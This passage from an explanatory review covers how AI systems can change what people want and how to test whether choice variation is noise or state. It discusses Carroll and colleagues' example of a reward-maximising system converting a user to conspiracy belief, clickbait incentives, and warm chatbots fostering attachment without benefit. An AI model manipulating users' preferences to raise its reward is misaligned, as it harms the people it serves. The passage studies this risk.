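Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner could do this. They made versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

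At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Developers who train chatbots on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm manner after a month. Yet people who had used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having AI companions in future. They showed no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

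The study also classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because about 25% of people would fall into that group if both trends were random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

In Baucells and Sarin's model, an ordinary habit makes people enjoy something less and miss it more, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake either. But if a system creates such a habit and the person gains nothing from it, creating it is hard to justify, however much the person now wants to continue.

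### Which version of a person counts?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. This model usually has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

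In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees is worth −100 to him. Seeing it turns him into a believer, so each later one is worth +100. If showing nothing is worth 0, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. The original Bob would never want to be shown conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob always would, so no policy is best for both.

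Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets more clicks now but makes people trust the system less later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general, and they then compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Encourages making people easier to please |
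| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views or cause later misery |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development, and can still encourage influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit almost nothing |
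| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version's, which the designer picks as correct | Someone must decide which is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version's: all must find the policy at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Counting only a person's initial judgement can serve them badly, as Carroll and colleagues show with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial wish would push him into that life and keep him there. They also describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Holding her to the first instruction protects her from temptation but also prevents her from changing her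 mind.

Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommenders to maximise total engagement comes closest to real-time reward, and that standard chatbot training resembles final reward because annotators judge a response after reading it. Sharma and colleagues found some support for the worry about chatbots, since conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. However, users chose whether to give ratings, and some may simply like to defer to a chatbot.

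The two-song listener shows that the right objective depends on the kind of change. If satiation is part of θ, the best schedule for the listener comes from real-time reward, the same objective that converts Bob. It plays song A every third period. Initial reward would play A constantly, even as the listener tired of it, because only the fresh listener's judgement would count. The constrained objective would never play A, since every play causes satiation that would not otherwise occur.

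The fresh and satiated listeners don't disagree, since both accept that A is better after a rest. A designer can therefore treat satiation as a fact about the situation, like an empty fridge, and keep a single reward function. Bob's two versions, however, disagree about the same situation. Carroll and colleagues note that designers must decide what belongs to the person's cognitive state and what belongs to the outside world. Hunger can mostly be treated like satiation. The late-night craving often can't, because the person objects to it at noon, and anger could be treated either way.

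### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that it is unclear what serving someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. They think a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on, rather than choose among a person's preferences. A good human assistant would order dinner for a hungry employer without discussion, but might suggest leaving an angry email until the morning.

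Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep preferences but focus on how they develop. They describe layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and propose that systems should limit their own influence on all of them. When a person's wants change, the person should endorse the change on reflection, and the change should rest on accurate beliefs. The second condition matters because the converted Bob would meet the first. But a system that applied it would have to judge which of a user's beliefs are true.

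More papers extend Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view than rebut it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, accepts that standards suited to a system's role may sometimes override what people prefer. One reason for caution is Sharma and colleagues' argument that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions.

Standards still depend partly on preferences, because much of being a good assistant is doing what people ask. They can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that preference training targets a snapshot taken when the data was collected, and a fixed list of standards would have the same problem.

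For the feed and the angry message, a delay may satisfy several standards at once. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some participants could extend a time limit only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. If the temptation fades quickly, what a person wants after the wait is closer to what they wanted when they set the limit, and they can still choose to continue. A chatbot could write the message to the sister and offer to hold it until morning. Waiting does little harm if the anger turns out to be justified, because the person can still send the message.

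## How to test whether variation is noise or state

Most of these design choices matter only if a state is changing what people want. The four main ways to check this are listed from least to most demanding.

| Test | What it needs | If it finds an effect | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle existing records | Choices in order | The order isn't random, for whatever reason | A state may change too irregularly to leave a pattern |
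| Predict unseen choices | Records of possible causes | The records help prediction, whether or not they show the cause | Something unrecorded may still matter |
| Repeat questions in known states | New answers from the same people | Answers differ between those states | Those states matter little for those questions |
| Randomise what came before | Control over what people see | Past exposure changes choices | Exposure matters little over the gaps tested |

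### Looking for order

A jumbled record of ten As and ten Bs would be unremarkable if the choices were coin flips, but a perfectly alternating record with the same totals would appear, on average, only once in 524,288 sets of 20 flips. Imperfect alternation can also be evidence against noise, since coin flips produce 15 or more of the 19 possible switches only about 1% of the time.

Most people don't like two songs equally, so it is better to compare each person's sequence of choices with shuffled copies of it, which keep the total for each song the same. Ten choices of song A and ten of song B can appear in 184,756 orders, and only two of those alternate perfectly.

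Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Look Sequential?*, trained recommenders on 15 datasets and then had them predict from shuffled histories. On two music datasets, accuracy fell by 68% to 96%. On records of places people visited or reviewed (Yelp, Gowalla and Foursquare), it fell by 8% at most. Order clearly matters in music, but albums and playlists also put songs in order, so the result doesn't show that anyone got tired of a song. The researchers had also merged immediate repeats, which removed some of the best evidence about satiation.

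A more difficult problem is that people don't choose randomly even when they try to. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that people paid to write strings of eight coin flips that would pass as random switched between heads and tails too often. An annotator with no preference who tries to spread their answers evenly could therefore look satiated. This makes perfect alternation weaker evidence against indifference than against independent random choice.

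Patterns in the order of choices also don't prove that past choices caused later ones. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, simulated choices from a model with two hidden states reproduced a monkey's long runs of repeated decisions and the apparent effects of its past behaviour. The trial schedule can create patterns too. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* traced one pattern in mouse choices to a rule that followed certain errors with an easy trial on the same side.

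### Predicting unseen choices

A pattern is more useful if it helps to predict choices that weren't used to fit the model. To test this, the analyst should start with a model in which each person has their own tastes, because lasting differences between people can otherwise look like effects of history. The analyst then adds the person's last choice, the time since that choice or the hour of the day, and checks whether the predictions improve.

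*Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* ran a similar test on mice that had to respond to sounds or images. A model with one fixed way of responding predicted 70% of an example mouse's unseen choices, while a model with four states, which inferred the current state from earlier trials, predicted 78%. The improvement is good evidence that something about the mouse was changing, but the states are only labels for patterns in its behaviour.

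Flexible models need stricter checks because they can fit chance patterns. The test choices should all come after the training data. If an analyst holds back only each person's last choice, the model could learn from what other people did later, so Klenitskiy and colleagues set aside the period after a single date. An analyst can also shuffle the choice history, as Dubé and colleagues did with shopping trips, and check that the real history improves predictions more than the shuffled one.

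It also helps to know how much better any model could do. Fudenberg and colleagues measure this with

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

A lookup table estimates the lowest achievable error by predicting the average past outcome for each combination of recorded circumstances. For example, 179 students said how much various lotteries were worth to them. In predicting their answers, a naive rule had an error of 103.81, a model called cumulative prospect theory had 67.38, and the table had 65.58. The model reduced the naive rule's error by 36.43, compared with 38.23 for the table, so it was 95% complete even though its error was far from zero.

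For the made-up coin flips, the best theory was only 14% complete at predicting the eighth flip from the first seven. A table that used only the number of heads so far was 59% complete. The full table had 128 rows, with about 170 strings per row. With a tenth of the data, the full table did worse than always guessing 50%, so a ceiling estimated from sparse records can be badly wrong.

The ceiling also depends on what the system records. If it records only the songs on offer, the best achievable accuracy for the two-song listener is 50%, so fixed scores look as good as possible. Recording the last song played as well raises the ceiling to 100%. In the lottery study, sorting people into three groups by a few of their other answers reduced the table's error to 55.45, so some of the apparent noise came from lasting differences between people.

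A model can also be nearly complete because it could have fitted almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with restrictiveness, which measures how poorly a model fits invented behaviour. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, takes the model's parameters from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness under this test, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept 3%. Researchers could test a satiation model this way by estimating recovery rates from one group of listeners and using them to predict another group's choices.

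Even a very flexible model can't show that the variation it fails to predict is noise. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) used neural networks to predict choices in a game where people sometimes seem to explore at random. The networks found structure that simpler models had missed, but choices remained harder to predict when people had more turns left. The paper acknowledges that unmeasured influences would look like noise even if they fully determined the choices.

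### Repeating questions in known states

Suppose a listener's ratings of a song average 8 when the listener is fresh and 4 when satiated, with each state occurring half the time and a variance of 1 within each. The overall average is 6, and each state's average is 2 away from it, which adds a variance of 2² = 4. The total variance is therefore 5, and state accounts for 80% of it. The remaining 20% may be noise or the effect of another state that nobody recorded.

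The 80% figure depends on how often each state occurs. If the listener were satiated only a tenth of the time, the state would add 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² = 1.44 to the variance and account for 59% of the total variance.

Detecting a small difference between states takes many repeated scores. The table shows how many scores are needed in each state for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the variance within a state is known to be 1.

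| Difference between average scores | Share of variance due to state | Scores needed in each state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 20% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 63 |

Measuring the variance within a state takes at least two scores per state from the same person. Even if state has no real effect, the averages for each state will differ by chance. With two scores per state, these chance differences would make state appear to add a variance of 0.25 on average, or 20% of the total. Analysts need to subtract this expected amount before they report the share due to state.

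Remembering an earlier answer can make state seem either less or more important than it is. If the satiated listener gives equal weight to their current enjoyment and the 8 they gave before, their average score when satiated will be 6 instead of 4, and the apparent variance due to state will fall from 4 to 1. But if they copy earlier scores only within the same state, the leftover variance shrinks and state seems more important than it is.

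People may forget their answers sooner than they forget the items. In the comics experiment by Leqi and colleagues, participants were about 90% accurate when asked whether they had seen a comic, but only about 70% accurate when asked whether they had rated it 5 or higher. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

For comparisons, researchers can measure how often two answers match instead of their variance. Suppose an annotator prefers A when fresh and B when tired, and makes an error 5% of the time. Two answers in the same state will match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, and two answers in opposite states will match 9.5% of the time. If the annotator flips a coin instead, both rates will be 50%. Annotators may remember and repeat a recent answer, so same-state and opposite-state pairs should have the same time gaps between answers.

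*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* applied similar reasoning to repeated games. If someone picks A 70% of the time, and each choice is independent, their answers to two identical games will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the answers differ less often than that, something about the game that the model missed is probably influencing both. The study concluded that people's variability was partly random and partly deterministic.

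*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when language models scored answers over 50 repeats of 29 questions, 55.3% of the variance was between questions and 44.7% was between repeats of the same question. The variance between repeats can reasonably be called noise, because these models choose their words partly at random. A person's mood and tiredness would change over 50 repeats, so their variance between repeats could partly reflect changes in state.

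An agreement rate can also miss structure in how answers change. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones, but shifted by one step. There was only one reader, so we can't tell how common such shifts are.

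*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded slight preferences. Discarding inconsistent answers like these makes sense if they are mostly noise, but it would also exclude a slight preference that reliably reverses when someone is tired.

### Checking for cycles instead

Researchers can avoid a second session by checking whether someone's choices are transitive, meaning that a person who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes this as a cheaper measure of consistency that also avoids the extra fatigue of repeating questions. The score adjusts for chance:

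K = (share of transitive triples − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Someone answering at random makes transitive choices in 48% of triples if ties are allowed and 75% if they aren't. After correcting for chance, an annotator whose choices are transitive 90% of the time scores 0.81 with ties and 0.60 without. Amidei considers the measure unsuitable when annotators can't declare a tie. It also works badly for vague criteria such as "overall quality", because someone may judge one pair on grammar and the next on style.

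Preferences can be transitive without being stable. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe made each choice 15 times. Their answers varied, but the pattern was consistent with transitive preferences. A person whose whole ranking changes with their mood could also pass every transitivity check within a single session.

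Combining sessions can also hide cyclic preferences. *The individual true and error model* describes a person who prefers 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 on 66% of occasions, and has the opposite preferences on the rest. This person's preferences always form a cycle, but their combined choice frequencies still pass a standard test of transitivity.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested language models, which researchers can question repeatedly without tiring them. Under a single noisy ranking, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models' choices broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. A mixture of several rankings often predicted unseen choices better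 than a single ranking did.

But choices can break the rule without a mixture, as in Xing's example of a flaw that raters rarely notice, where nobody's preferences change. If a single ranking fails, that is a reason to look for a state, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

### Randomising what came before

A service can learn more by deciding at random what people see, so that their tastes don't determine their history. The comics experiment randomly assigned 40 people to read five series in rotation and 38 to read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. For all five series, people who rarely read comics gave higher ratings when the series rotated, while daily readers gave higher ratings when each series came in a block. For one political series, the differences were 1.5 points in one direction and 0.7 in the other. Opposite effects can nearly cancel, so the average effect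 over everyone could be much smaller than the effect in either group.

The groups of daily and occasional readers had only 16 to 23 people in each condition, so this difference needs another test. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled ratings as if those from the same person were unrelated. A new experiment should resample people and keep each person's ratings together, since a generous reader may give high ratings throughout.

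To test whether annotators tire of flowery chatbot answers, a developer could have 200 annotators complete four sessions on different days. Each session would include 40 comparisons and the same twelve target pairs, each with one flowery answer and one plain one. The target pairs would come first in two randomly chosen sessions and last in the other two. Half of the annotators would see flowery answers in the 40 other comparisons, and the rest would see plain answers of the same length. The answers would swap sides at random, and annotators could say they had no preference.

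If only people who had just read many flowery answers chose them less often late in a session, satiation would be the best explanation. If the decline were equal in both groups, general tiredness would be more likely. If choices reversed as often between two early tests as between an early and a late one, neither satiation nor tiredness would explain much of the inconsistency. The experiment should detect a difference of about 8 percentage points between the groups' average shifts if individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points.

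A music service could run its test within its ordinary recommendations. Once a listener has finished a song three times, the service would randomly choose whether to play it one or three more times before withholding it, and whether to withhold it for one, three, seven or fourteen days. The song would return at the same hour, so that the effects of a listener's daily routine aren't mistaken for recovery. Some listeners, probably those who like the song most, would play it themselves during the break. The analysis should therefore compare listeners by the break they were assigned, even if they cut it short.

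If extra plays led to more skips and longer rests reversed the effect, that would be good evidence of satiation. If extra plays led to more skips but rest didn't reverse the effect, the boredom might be lasting. If neither affected skipping, the skips would probably have another cause, although people can also tire of a song without skipping it.

With a finishing rate of about 80%, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points would take roughly 6,300 returns in each of the eight groups. A large service could easily collect that many, but estimating one listener's recovery rate is much harder. Detecting even a 20-point difference would take 63 returns after each length of rest, which means more than a year of weekly tests for one song. The service would have to combine data from similar listeners and songs, and its estimate for any one person would remain uncertain.

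### When the result should change the system

A service can act on satiation before it is sure of it. Suppose it knows that song A is worth 3 when fresh and song B is worth 1.8, but not whether the listener tires of A. If they don't, playing A every third period and B otherwise gives 2.2 per period instead of 3, a loss of 0.8. If they tire of A as the two-song listener does, playing it constantly gives 0 per period in the long run, while spacing it out gives 2.06. Spacing A out is therefore better whenever the probability of satiation is above 0.8 / (0.8 + 2.06) = 28%. If satiation were milder, the service would need stronger evidence.

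Finding that variation reflects a state may make less difference for a chatbot, because developers usually can't tell which state a future user will be in. But if tiredness makes annotators miss errors, the developer should fix the annotation process, since users don't want answers based on careless reading.

None of these tests can prove that the remaining variation is noise, because something always goes unmeasured. A hidden state that changes unpredictably and leaves no trace is equivalent to noise in practice, since a system can't respond to it. The tests also can't show whether a state they identify works like satiation or like temptation.

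Measuring states can also intrude on people's privacy. Session position and the time since the last play are usually in the logs, but records of meals, sleep and mood can reveal illness or show when someone is easiest to tempt. A small study of volunteers may make wider monitoring unnecessary. For example, if 200 volunteer annotators become careless after 40 comparisons, the developer can shorten everyone's sessions without tracking how tired anyone is.
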